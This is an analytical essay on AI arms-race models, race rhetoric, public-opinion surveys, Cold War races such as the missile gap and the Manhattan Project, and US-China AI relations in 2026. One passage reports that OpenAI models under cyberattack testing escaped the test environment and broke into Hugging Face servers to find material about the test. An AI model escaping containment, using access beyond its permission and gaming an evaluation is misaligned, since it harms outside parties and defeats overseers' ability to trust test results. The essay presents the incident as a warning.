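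Companies have an incentive to exaggerate the strategic stakes. According to Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an AGI "Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded it was a sales pitch.

### The dispute over race rhetoric

Researchers worried about such claims before most politicians made them. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) considered the risks of an actual AI race and of describing AI development as one, including corner-cutting on safety and a greater chance of conflict. They also looked for ways to describe AI development that would encourage cooperation. One way to do this in the model is to emphasise shared benefits, which raises *b*.

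Ó hÉigeartaigh made a stronger claim in 2025, which Rendall and colleagues quote: the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the story a dangerous fiction because believing it could make it true. If China isn't racing but American leaders think it is, they will speed up, and China will then have a reason to race. Even if Ó hÉigeartaigh is wrong and China is already racing, the same mechanism could make a slow race faster.

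Transformer's article, based on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, traces how American companies and officials have used the story since 2017. When California considered a bill in 2024 requiring companies to test powerful models for safety, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In its proposals for the Trump administration's AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used competition with it to argue for faster data centre construction and looser copyright rules. The Biden administration restricted chip exports to win the race, while David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, argued that winning meant getting the world, including China, to run on American technology.

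This record shows that people find the story useful, but it doesn't show how much the story changes their decisions. Since both sides of the chip debate used the story, it can't fully explain why one side won. Companies that wanted less regulation would also have found other arguments without it.

The best-known defence of talking about strategic stakes is *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. It argued that superintelligence would give its owner a military advantage comparable only to that of nuclear weapons, and that the United States had to recognise this and build a large lead. The country could then use part of the lead to improve safety and negotiate international rules from a position of strength. In the Oxford model with public information, the leader's safety level would be *gap* × (1 + *d*)/*e*. If the essay raised *e* from 0.6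 to 0.9 and *d* from 0 to 0.5, and the US response widened the gap from 0.3 to 0.45, the safety level would rise from 0.5 to 0.75. If China responded to the same argument by working harder and the gap stayed at 0.3, the safety level would remain at 0.5.

Rendall and colleagues object that China might start a war to prevent the United States from getting superintelligence first, and that an American government that won the race might not care much about safety. The second objection applies directly to talk of strategic stakes, because a government can accept the argument about power while ignoring the one about danger.

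Katzke and Futerman reply that the two arguments can't be separated. For superintelligence to give a decisive military advantage, it would have to bring a sudden leap in military power and undermine nuclear deterrence. If it did, rivals would have good reason to attack the project before it was finished. A rapid leap would also leave little time to develop ways to control it, and the few people in charge of such a system could overpower their own country's democratic institutions.

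Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs give each state 10 for mutual restraint, 1 for mutual racing, 2 for racing alone and 0 for restraint against a racing rival. With these payoffs, restraint is the better choice if a state sees more than an 11 per cent chance that its rival will hold back too. If officials accept the claims about power but dismiss the rest, and so come to believe that racing alone is worth 9, that threshold rises to 50 per cent. If they value racing alone at more than 10, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. So Katzke and Futerman may be right about what follows from their assumptions, but a speech based only on the claims about power still makes a race more likely.

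Other critics doubt that any lead would be decisive. Lawfare points out that AI has no finish line like the Moon landing, and that new weapons have usually spread quickly to other countries able to build them. A Lowy Institute essay argues that Chinese laboratories would probably follow closely behind an American superintelligence. If these critics are right, losing would do less harm than the rhetoric suggests, and saying so would lower *e*. But their evidence comes mostly from technologies that improved slowly enough for rivals to copy, so it is less reassuring about a system that could quickly improve itself or disable a rival's programme.

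### What surveys have measured

Only one of the surveys discussed here randomly assigned people to different messages about an arms race. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial intelligence*, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,000 American adults. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a chapter of the same study, describes the experiment. Some participants read one of three short news articles:

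- One quoted a national security official and said the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China.
- One quoted Elon Musk and said an AI arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war.
- One gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Participants then rated two statements, one in favour of more military AI even if it risked a worse arms race, and one in favour of cooperating with China even if the United States lost some of its advantages.

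The article quoting Musk reduced agreement with more military investment by 27 per cent. The other articles had little effect. The Musk result suggests that warnings of danger can reduce support for racing, but it looks fragile because the Hawking article carried a similar warning and didn't clearly reduce support. The weak effect of the nationalist article doesn't show that race rhetoric is harmless, because everyone in the study, including those who read no article, had first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning.

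People also didn't see the two policies as alternatives. On average they weakly agreed with both, and their answers to the two were almost uncorrelated (−0.05). A politician could therefore promise both to beat China and to cooperate with it without seeming inconsistent to most voters.

In later polls, support depends on what people are told about rivals. In a 2025 Gallup survey of 3,128 adults, reported in Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025), 39 per cent supported developing AI weapons. Support rose to 53 per cent, and strong support about doubled to 25 per cent, when respondents were asked to suppose that another country was developing them. These figures come from two different questions, so the wording may account for some of the difference.

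Fear of losing the lead seems to influence opinions about regulation less. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter AI rules even when told this might give China the lead. Pew Research Center found that 43 per cent of Americans considered it extremely or very important for their country to lead in AI. Voters may accept a small delay in exchange for safer products but still want weapons that match a rival's.

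*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of several countries, found that people who saw AI as riskier more strongly preferred safety to innovation. That fits a model in which safety rises with *d*, although the study didn't test whether changing someone's view of the risk would change their preference. Respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the UK preferred international rules to national ones, but Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference. Greater fear of AI could therefore increase support for domestic rules in the two leading countries without creating much demand for a treaty.

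Studies of texts provide less evidence about effects. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compared one text each from a group that fears human extinction, an investor who wants AI to develop faster, and a group concerned with present harms. They argue that the traditions behind all three texts narrow the range of policies people consider, but a close reading of three texts can't show whether any government changed its policies because of them.

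These studies all concern the general public, but the relevant beliefs in the race models are those of a few officials and executives in each country. These people know more about AI, hear the arguments repeatedly and have careers that depend on the result.

### Whether safety needs the rivalry to get a hearing

A campaigner might reply that officials will ignore a warning about AI unless it mentions national power. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, told Transformer that it was an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". If nobody listens to the warning, *d* stays at 0, even if the campaigner has avoided raising *e*.

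The strength of this reply depends on how much rivalry the message has to stir up. In the example with *µ* at 2 and public information, a message about danger alone cut the risk from 27 to 19 per cent. If a version with some talk of strategic stakes raised *d* to 0.5 but also raised *e* from 0.6 to 0.75, it would cut the risk only to 23 per cent, about half as much. The mixed message is therefore better if it is more than about twice as likely to be listened to. If it raised *e* to 0.9, it would not reduce the risk at all, however many people heard it.

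There is some evidence that warnings of danger can get attention without any mention of rivalry. The 2023 statement on extinction risk named no rival country, and several governments set up AI safety institutes soon afterwards, though these had little power. Transformer's history suggests that concern about who would reach AGI first helped to produce the much more forceful chip controls. Officials may respond more to talk of rivalry because it supports things they already want to do, such as restricting China. But rivalry can also be used to argue against requiring American companies to slow down, as opponents of the California bill did.

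## Past technology races as tests of the models

States have raced for dangerous technologies before, with far more at stake than in a wargame or a contest for a £2 prize. Emery-Xu and colleagues apply their model to four Cold War cases, which they sort by whether capabilities were private or public and by how far the trailing state was behind a capable leader. Each cell of the table shows how much risk they think the trailing state took.

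| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Private information** | Low: South Africa's nuclear weapons | High: the race for long-range missiles |
| **Public information** | High: the space race | Low: the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |

In the model, weak states gamble and strong ones are careful when capabilities are private. When capabilities are public, a state gambles only if it is close enough to catch the leader. The missile race has the fullest records of the four races, and they don't fit the model well.

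### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Many Americans came to believe that the Soviet Union would soon have far more missiles than the United States. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this belief. In February 1959 he announced that mass production of ICBMs had begun, according to a CIA history reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*.

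Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Khrushchev's more famous boast, that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and date it to October 1957. Time's *The Thunderer Departs* places the line in his October 1960 speech to the United Nations General Assembly. That was too late to influence the first American estimates.

| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBMs in 1961 |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | As many as 500 |
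| 1960 | 50 (Army and Navy), 150 (CIA), 200 (Air Force) |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 (most agencies), about 50 (Air Force) |
| Actual number | 4 |

The first estimate comes from the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), an internal review of the mistake. The 1960 figures come from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). The third row is from the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), the declassified estimate that corrected the error. Historians on a panel recorded in the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy* give the actual number as four. One of them, John Prados, notes that no American estimate ever gave that number.

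The Air Force, which would operate most of the new American missiles, had a financial interest in a large Soviet threat. But even the Army and Navy expected about 12 times as many Soviet missiles as there were. The analysts had little evidence about deployment, and according to the CIA review, they decided that a lack of evidence for missiles didn't mean there were none. During 1961, satellite photographs and a Soviet colonel who spied for the West showed that the estimates were too high.

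Emery-Xu and colleagues say the United States had 40 ICBMs when it discovered the mistake, and over 1,000 by 1965. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives 13 for 1960 and 60 for 1961, so 40 is plausible for a date in between. The force passed 1,000 a little later than they say, with 897 missiles in 1965 and 1,054 in 1966.

These figures count against the idea that a false belief drove the build-up. The American force grew more than seventeenfold after officials learned that the United States was ahead. Some of those missiles were already on order, but the government could have cancelled them. Timothy Naftali told the JFK Library panel that President Kennedy asked why the country needed so many. The answer was that nobody wanted the political blame if the Soviet Union started a large programme and overtook the United States a few years later.

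In December 1962, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara advised Kennedy to work out how many nuclear weapons the country needed and then "take that requirement and double it and buy it", according to a transcript in Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction* (2014). When the US force reached 200, Time's *200 on target* reported that it was at least twice the size of the Soviet force and that the government wanted more than 1,000. A false alarm about a rival can therefore start a programme that continues after everyone in charge knows the alarm was false.

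### Whether a false belief fits the model

With private information, a state in the model may misjudge one rival, but its guesses would be right on average over many races. A state's safety level depends on its own capability, so a capable state is careful. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat the United States, the more capable state, as the laggard because it believed it was behind, a mistake that players in their model never make.

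Assuming that the players overestimate how capable a state can be doesn't solve the problem. With two players and no luck, a state's safety level under private information is its capability divided by the sum of 1 and its enmity, however high the players think capabilities can go. The missile gap looks more like a case of mistaken public information, since American officials acted on a false estimate of one particular rival.

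American intelligence overestimated Soviet forces for years. Those repeated errors count against a model whose players are right on average, though a single bad estimate wouldn't. Before the missile gap there was a bomber gap. At a 1955 air show, the Soviet Union flew the same bombers past foreign observers several times, and American intelligence predicted that it would have 500 bombers by 1961. When CIA analysts showed that Soviet factories couldn't be building that many, the figure of 500 reappeared in the forecasts for missiles, according to Fred Kaplan, another member of the panel.

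CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* acknowledges that the estimates tended to be too low later in the 1960s. The errors may partly have cancelled out over two decades, but that did not help the government decide in 1961 how many missiles to order.

The two sides also had different information, whereas the model assumes they have the same. A US Army colonel, William Whalen, was spying for the Soviet Union and had access to the American estimates, so Khrushchev could find out how well the bluff was working. On the American side, secrecy kept the corrected figure from spreading. Eisenhower couldn't refute the critics without revealing the spy planes. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at RAND, told The Real News Network that if he had shared the true figure with his RAND colleagues, they would all have lost their access to secret information.

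In October 1961 the US deputy defense secretary announced that the United States knew it was ahead. The gap was now large and public, which according to the table should have made the Soviet Union careful. Naftali, drawing on Soviet records, says that Khrushchev responded by pressuring the United States around the world, and that this led to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

This reaction looks more like that of the frustrated laggard in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which is behind but could still win by cutting corners. The Soviet Union had few ICBMs but, according to the September 1961 estimate, had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles. Such missiles could reach much of the United States from Cuba. But Khrushchev also wanted to protect Cuba from invasion, so the missile balance may not have been his main motive.

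The missile gap provides little evidence about safety, which is what race models are meant to predict. Emery-Xu and colleagues count the build-up itself as the danger, but the number of missiles a state builds doesn't show how carefully it builds them. The Soviet side offers a better example of cutting corners. In October 1960, a new missile exploded on its launch pad and killed dozens of people, including the commander of the Soviet missile forces, as Time's *On Soviet Missile Development* recounts from Khrushchev's memoirs. The launch crew had been working on a fully fuelled rocket to save time. The Soviet Union, which really was behind, was taking the larger risks, but the harm fell on its own people rather than its rival.

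### Sputnik, South Africa and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The space race is supposed to show what happens when a small gap becomes public. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, Sputnik surprised American leaders, who had given their own satellite programme low priority, and the United States then hurried to launch a satellite within four months. A first attempt failed in December 1957, and another succeeded at the end of January.

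Eisenhower was probably less surprised than this implies. Ryan and Keeley, in *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, quote Andrew Goodpaster, Eisenhower's staff secretary, as saying that the president had been worrying about such a launch for at least three years. The launch mattered to Eisenhower because of what it revealed about Soviet missiles.

The space race and the missile race are hard to count as separate cases because they involved the same two countries in the same years, and the rocket that launched Sputnik was a version of the first Soviet ICBM. The launch made it public that the Soviet Union could build such a rocket, but how many it had built remained private information.

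Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that the space race was probably less dangerous than many other races. They illustrate its risks with the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, long after the race to the Moon had ended. The Apollo 1 fire and the crash of Soyuz 1 in 1967 would be better examples, since they killed four people while both countries were hurrying to reach the Moon. Both countries then stopped launching crews for about a year and a half or longer. Models in which players choose a safety level only once can't represent that response.

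South Africa fits its cell less well. Emery-Xu and colleagues say it assembled its first thermonuclear weapon in 1979 and had built five more by 1990. The total of six is right, but these were simple fission bombs, which are much easier to make than thermonuclear ones. South Africa was therefore far behind the superpowers and far ahead of its neighbours, so the gap was large in either comparison.

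South Africa's nuclear programme wasn't entirely secret. In 1977 a Soviet satellite photographed a test site in the Kalahari, and pressure from both superpowers stopped South Africa from using it. The fact that no neighbour started a nuclear programme in response is weak evidence that secrecy prevented a race, because few of them could have started one even if they had known everything.

The fourth case is the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that most states without nuclear weapons know that racing would be futile and prefer help with civilian nuclear power. They give Argentina and Brazil as examples of countries that could build a bomb but don't. Yet both stayed outside the treaty until the 1990s and ran secret nuclear programmes. The two countries ended their rivalry by agreeing to inspect each other's facilities. This is closer to the models where restraint depends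 on seeing what a rival does.

The treaty also doesn't help us choose between rival models, because the bargain in *The IAEA Solution* and protection by nuclear-armed allies would each explain the same restraint. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, when enmity is high, a laggard far behind the leader is no more careful than one close behind.

### The atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb, is the standard example of scientists accepting a risk to everyone because they feared a rival. At secret meetings in Berkeley in the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere or the oceans and destroy nearly all life. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Teller's calculations turned out to be flawed, but some worry persisted until the first test, Trinity, in July 1945. The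 paper says the physicists went ahead partly because the United States feared a German bomb.

Emery-Xu and colleagues add that Teller privately urged the government to delay. According to most histories, the physicist Hans Bethe soon found mistakes in Teller's calculation, and the group carried on.

Fear of Germany does explain why the project began. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Einstein later said that if he had known Germany would fail, he "would have done nothing for the bomb." Emery-Xu and colleagues say he wrote this to Roosevelt, but their source is a 1947 issue of Newsweek, and Roosevelt died in 1945. Einstein's warning is an early example of the problem facing governance advocates, because a scientist who feared what a technology might do helped persuade a government to develop it.

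Fear of Germany can't explain the timing of the Trinity test. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had captured documents showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, and Germany surrendered two months before the test. Yet only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left the Manhattan Project because the German threat had gone. The next competitor, the Soviet Union, didn't test a bomb until 1949. In a race model, a leader with no rival close behind takes full precautions, but Emery-Xu and colleagues mention in a note that the project continued to take unnecessary risks after Germany was clearly going to lose.

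If the physicists still thought in 1945 that the Trinity test had a real chance of igniting the atmosphere, they went ahead for reasons other than the race. The war with Japan was killing people every day, and President Truman wanted a result before meeting Stalin at Potsdam. Most race models leave out such reasons not to delay. If the physicists instead considered the danger negligible by then, they had no precaution left to skip, and the test isn't an example of cutting corners.

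Emery-Xu and colleagues also use the project to illustrate rising decisiveness. As scientists became more certain that a bomb would work, they stopped publishing their results and the government spent far more, eventually about 0.4 per cent of national income in a year. But the United States also entered the war in December 1941, so enmity rose along with decisiveness. Publishing also isn't a safety precaution in the model's sense, since it helps rivals build a bomb and doesn't prevent accidents. The paper gives no figures for its claim that spending on safety fell relative to other spending.

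### Soviet biological weapons

The Soviet biological weapons programme did cause a disaster. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Emery-Xu and colleagues wrongly date the leak to April 1982 and put the deaths at over 100, a figure that comes from less certain estimates.

They report that Soviet biologists put speed ahead of safety because they feared that the United States would catch up. But the United States had ended its offensive programme in 1969, and both countries had joined a treaty banning biological weapons. As with the missile gap, a false belief could explain why the Soviet Union kept racing, and so could the ambitions of the people who ran the Soviet programme.

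The race may not have caused the leak. According to Ken Alibek, a senior figure in the programme who later moved to the United States, workers had removed a clogged filter and the next shift didn't know it was missing. Hurry may have made such mistakes more likely, but race models describe a deliberate exchange of safety for speed, and replacing a filter would hardly have slowed the programme.

Laboratories also have accidents when nobody is racing. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a study of high-security American laboratories that found about one accidental infection for every 100 years of full-time work. To show that competition made the Soviet programme more dangerous, a researcher would need to compare its accident rate with that of similar laboratories under less pressure. Secrecy makes that difficult. The Soviet government blamed the Sverdlovsk deaths on contaminated meat, and the Russian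 president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the military's responsibility in 1992, after the Soviet Union had broken up.

### Choosing cases that fit

Emery-Xu and colleagues fairly call their cases illustrations, but they also say the model can explain how laggards behaved in them. They chose the cases knowing how each one ended. A stronger test would begin with a list of dangerous technologies and include the states that never tried to build them. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that most states have never had a nuclear weapons programme and that their model can't explain why, because it takes entry into the race as given.

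Nobody measured enmity before looking at the outcomes, so it can be used to explain almost any result. Emery-Xu and colleagues say North Korea raced for a bomb because its enmity was high enough. They also say enmity between South Africa and the superpowers was relatively high, yet no race followed. In their model, whether disclosure makes a race safer or more dangerous depends on decisiveness, but they give no value for decisiveness in any of the four cases, so the model could also have fitted a case with the opposite outcome.

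The United States spent over 4 per cent of its federal budget on its space agency from 1964 to 1966, when it already knew it was ahead in missiles. Prestige is a likely reason. The model can accommodate this motive because enmity measures how much worse a rival's victory is, whatever the reason.

Domestic politics is harder to include because it means a state isn't a single player. During the missile gap controversy, Air Force officers leaked high estimates to the press, and Democrats used the issue against a Republican president. CIA analysts saw a chance to establish themselves as experts on military questions. Each group may have acted sensibly for its own purposes while the country bought more missiles than it needed.

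### How rivals react to each other

Statistical studies avoid some of these problems because they cover many arms races. As Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise them, early work by Richardson and Wallace found that rapid arms build-ups and wars tended to occur together. Horn (1987) found that brief periods of rapid arming didn't raise the risk of war. Sample (1997) found that most arms races were associated with a higher chance of conflict, except those that involved nuclear weapons or bitter rivals.

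The second exception is surprising if enmity makes races dangerous. Bitter rivals may be so likely to fight anyway that an arms race adds little to the risk, or they may be more careful because they expect the worst. These studies measure war, whereas race models predict accidents with a new technology. The studies also can't easily separate cause from effect, since states that expect a war have good reason to arm beforehand.

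The studies don't show how strongly one side's build-up causes the other's, which matters most for judging whether a policy will intensify a race. By 1967, McNamara believed the effect was strong. In *Mutual Deterrence*, a speech that year, he said that each side's actions, and even its potential actions, necessarily triggered reactions from the other, and he called this the cause of the arms race. He also argued that security required planning for the "worst plausible case", whatever the Soviet Union intended. If both sides plan that way, each will treat the other's precautions as a threat, and the race could continue without any hostile intent.

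Harold Brown, a later defense secretary, saw less of a connection. Arms Control Wonk quotes him as saying that the Soviet Union kept adding weapons whether the United States was speeding up or slowing down. The late 1960s fit both views. After 1966 the number of American ICBMs levelled off, while the Soviet Union built more than the CIA had forecast. It may have intended to do so regardless, or it may have been responding to the American build-up of a few years earlier. New missiles take years to develop and deploy, so a response would have appeared only after the Americans had stopped.

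## Whether the United States and China behave as the models assume

Race models that treat each country as one player leave out the companies that build the most advanced AI in both the United States and China. They also assume that both countries want the same prize, that the first to reach it wins, that safety work slows development, that the countries' hostility toward each other stays constant, and that a disaster would hurt everyone. None of these assumptions fits the evidence from 2025 and 2026 completely, and two fit it badly.

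### One player per country

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on testing advanced AI models and giving officials early access to them. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes this framework as voluntary. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), officials could get access up to 30 days before release, and the order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which didn't return until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice.

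The same government wants a stake in these companies' success. Transformer reports that senior officials discussed acquiring shares in major AI companies, and that Sam Altman suggested OpenAI might give some up voluntarily. The Chinese commentator Zhou (周, 2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* ("From technological change to global governance"), puts the proposed stake at about 5 per cent. Zhou also cites reports that the US military used generative AI to choose targets in Iran, although the Defense Department had listed Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. Zhou thinks this shows a deep conflict inside the US government over who controls AI.

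Officials also disagree about China. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent mentioned differences with the commerce secretary over chip restrictions, then played them down.

China isn't a single developer either. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites a count of nearly 1,000 Chinese large language models. Several leading Chinese companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can download and run them. The Chinese government couldn't recall such a model the way the US government had Anthropic's withdrawn.

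The assumption therefore doesn't accurately describe either country, but it could still be a reasonable simplification if governments can make their companies slow down. The June withdrawal suggests that the US government can use its existing powers to take a model off the market. That makes the moratorium studied by Roussel and colleagues somewhat more realistic, because in their model the state decides whether to pause. But a company that withdraws a model from customers may still be able to use it internally and train its successor.

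Release controls might make it harder for rivals to slow down together. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a company gains more from racing in secret when the delay between developing a system and deploying it is longer, and a 30-day review adds to that delay. An extra month matters little when pacing can survive a delay of years, as in the earlier example, but it would matter more if AI developed much faster. Officials with early access would see the hidden progress, but rivals wouldn't unless the officials told them. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) suggests that officials are unlikely to do so.

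The results for two states, such as the frustrated laggard in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, depend most on the assumption that states are the players. If companies are the real players, the closest rivals may both be American. Better relations with China would then do little to make the leader more careful.

### The same prize

American officials now often talk about superintelligence, but partly because the government has renamed AI. According to *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), Trump signed an order on 29 September telling federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official documents. The order gave regulators 60 days to define the new term.

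Three days earlier, the two countries had announced a dialogue on AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports the White House's claim that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". But *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, and the Chinese one refers only to "AI". The White House's use of the term is therefore poor evidence that either government is trying to build a system more capable than any human.

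Chinese writing on policy puts more emphasis on the economy. Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) calls AI a strategic technology and asks for room to experiment so that it can strengthen the "real economy". The essay, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), appeared in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. Zhou describes AI as mainly a tool for raising productivity. The scholar Jiang Yuhao complains that heavy investment in AI has produced few gains outside the technology sector, according to ChinaTechNews's summary of Jiang's response to the American name change.

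Some Chinese companies have larger ambitions. Roussel and colleagues mention that Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, announced a roadmap towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, cited this announcement to argue that an American moratorium would give China an enormous advantage.

In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) surveys Chinese views and also reports that the developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI, "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence.

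Parekh (2026), in *The AI Existential Risk Essays, US vs China*, finds that the heads of Chinese AI companies, unlike their American counterparts, don't write essays about losing control of AI. This is evidence about how much they worry in public, but they could be just as ambitious.

Some Chinese companies seem to want AGI, as American ones do, but it isn't known whether China's leaders do. If they were trying to build superintelligence, they would have good reason to talk publicly only about using AI in places like factories and hospitals. The difference between pursuing AGI and pursuing industrial uses may also matter less over time, because a system that could do most jobs in industry would be close to AGI whatever its builders called it.

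In a race model, China's aims affect both enmity and whether China is in the race. Suppose the United States leads by 0.3 in the Oxford model with public information. If China's enmity is 0.9, the United States chooses a safety level of only 0.33. If China mainly wants useful products and its enmity is 0.3, the United States takes full precautions. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the American decision depended on whether the chance of China building superintelligence was 20 per cent or 5 per cent. The published evidence on Chinese aims isn't nearly good enough to tell those two estimates apart.

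### A finish line with one winner

Chinese developers have stayed close behind the leading American ones. Zhou reports that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, ranked fourth among the 189 models that the research firm Artificial Analysis tested, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 scored higher than GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos 5 on one part of a cybersecurity benchmark. Zhou concludes that the gap between the two countries keeps narrowing.

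These are favourable examples, and the estimated gap depends heavily on the choice of test, as CAISI's estimates of two and eight months for DeepSeek showed. But by either estimate, being first has so far brought a lead of months. Companies in other countries can also use the followers' models without waiting for a winner, because Chinese models with published weights cost, according to Zhou, a fraction of what comparable American ones do.

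American strategy doesn't depend on a clear finish line either. Bessent told CNBC that American companies needed to maintain their lead, which has no obvious end. In *Import AI 473*, Clark (2026) summarises a RAND strategy that treats the path to superintelligence as too uncertain for a single plan. RAND recommends spending now to keep options open, including on technology that could verify an international agreement. It still wants the United States to secure a geopolitical advantage, so it hasn't concluded that who reaches superintelligence first doesn't matter.

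The assumption, then, has not held for AI so far. It could become true if a system improved itself so quickly that nobody could catch up. According to Thorbecke, the Chinese government warns in its AI safety framework that AI may show a "self-accelerating trend". Past success in copying American models is weak evidence that followers could catch up with a system improving that quickly, because they had months to study each model they copied.

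The Oxford model and Tan's both depend on the race having a single winner. *Safety Not Guaranteed* also depends on this, because a competitor that is behind gambles only in the hope of a lasting victory. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* does not, because its firms earn profits throughout the race and the one behind never drops out.

A race without a finish line can still be unsafe. If the country that comes second deploys its system anyway, each side can leave some of the safety work to the other, as in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues.

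### Safety at the cost of speed

Anthropic's customers went without its two best models for 19 days in June. A 30-day review before release would use up about an eighth of an eight-month lead if the company couldn't do anything useful in the meantime. Companies also behave as though caution puts them at a disadvantage. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and Nvidia signed a voluntary safety agreement with the White House on the day of the order renaming AI. If caution had no downside, they would have less reason to want their competitors to sign as well.

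Two Chinese writers cite Europe as an example of caution doing harm. Zhong Yan's *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?") (钟言, 2026) argues that the EU's strict rules are bad for innovation. Zhou says 13 per cent of European companies use AI, a far lower share than in China or the United States. But Zhou also mentions Europe's dependence on American capital and chips, so the regulations can't explain the whole difference.

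An incident in July 2026 is evidence on the other side. OpenAI had relaxed the safety restrictions on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model to test how well they could carry out cyberattacks. Zhong Yan recounts that the models escaped from the test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, because they had inferred that it might hold material about the test. Zhong Yan compares them to an exam candidate who searches the teacher's office for the answers.

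A model that does this is dangerous and a worse product, and its developer can't trust the test results. Research that prevented such behaviour would make the model safer and more useful. RAND's strategy likewise includes investment in AI safety as a way to preserve an American advantage.

Safety therefore does slow developers down when it means waiting for a test or a staged release. The assumption that safety reduces speed is much weaker for research that makes AI do what its users intend. Nobody has measured the net effect on speed for a whole company, let alone a country.

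Every race model depends on this tradeoff, and its size can change which game the countries are playing. Suppose that in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, racing against a careful rival raised a country's chance of winning to 55 per cent instead of 75. The gain from racing would fall from 2 points to 0.4, which is less than the expected loss of 1 from a disaster. The game would then be a stag hunt, and each country would be careful if it thought the other was more than 40 per cent likely to be careful too.

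### Enmity that stays the same

Relations between the two governments changed quickly in the autumn of 2026. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described September talks, held alongside trade negotiations, as candid and constructive. Later that month, Trump hosted Xi Jinping at the White House. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. They also agreed to hold the next round of their new dialogue by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China called the dialogue an "important pathway" (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026).

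Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes them holding hands and briefly hugging. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action that uses AI. Trump said they would create "joint guardrails", though jacquesthibs notes that China's record of the meeting is short and adds little detail.

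The US Commerce Department issued its new rule on rented chips three days before that meeting, and *Qiushi* published Qing Yuan's essay the same day. Without naming the United States, Qing Yuan accuses "certain countries" of repeatedly imposing unilateral export controls and forming exclusive clubs that bypass the United Nations, and says these actions have eroded trust between the major powers and held back cooperation on military AI and joint risk assessment.

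That is a direct Chinese statement of the link between export controls and mistrust, but Qing Yuan had an obvious reason to make it whether or not Chinese leaders felt more hostile. Xi also still reached an understanding on military AI that week. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) are less optimistic about the future and consider the truce fragile, partly because of the new chip restrictions and an unfinished tariff deal.

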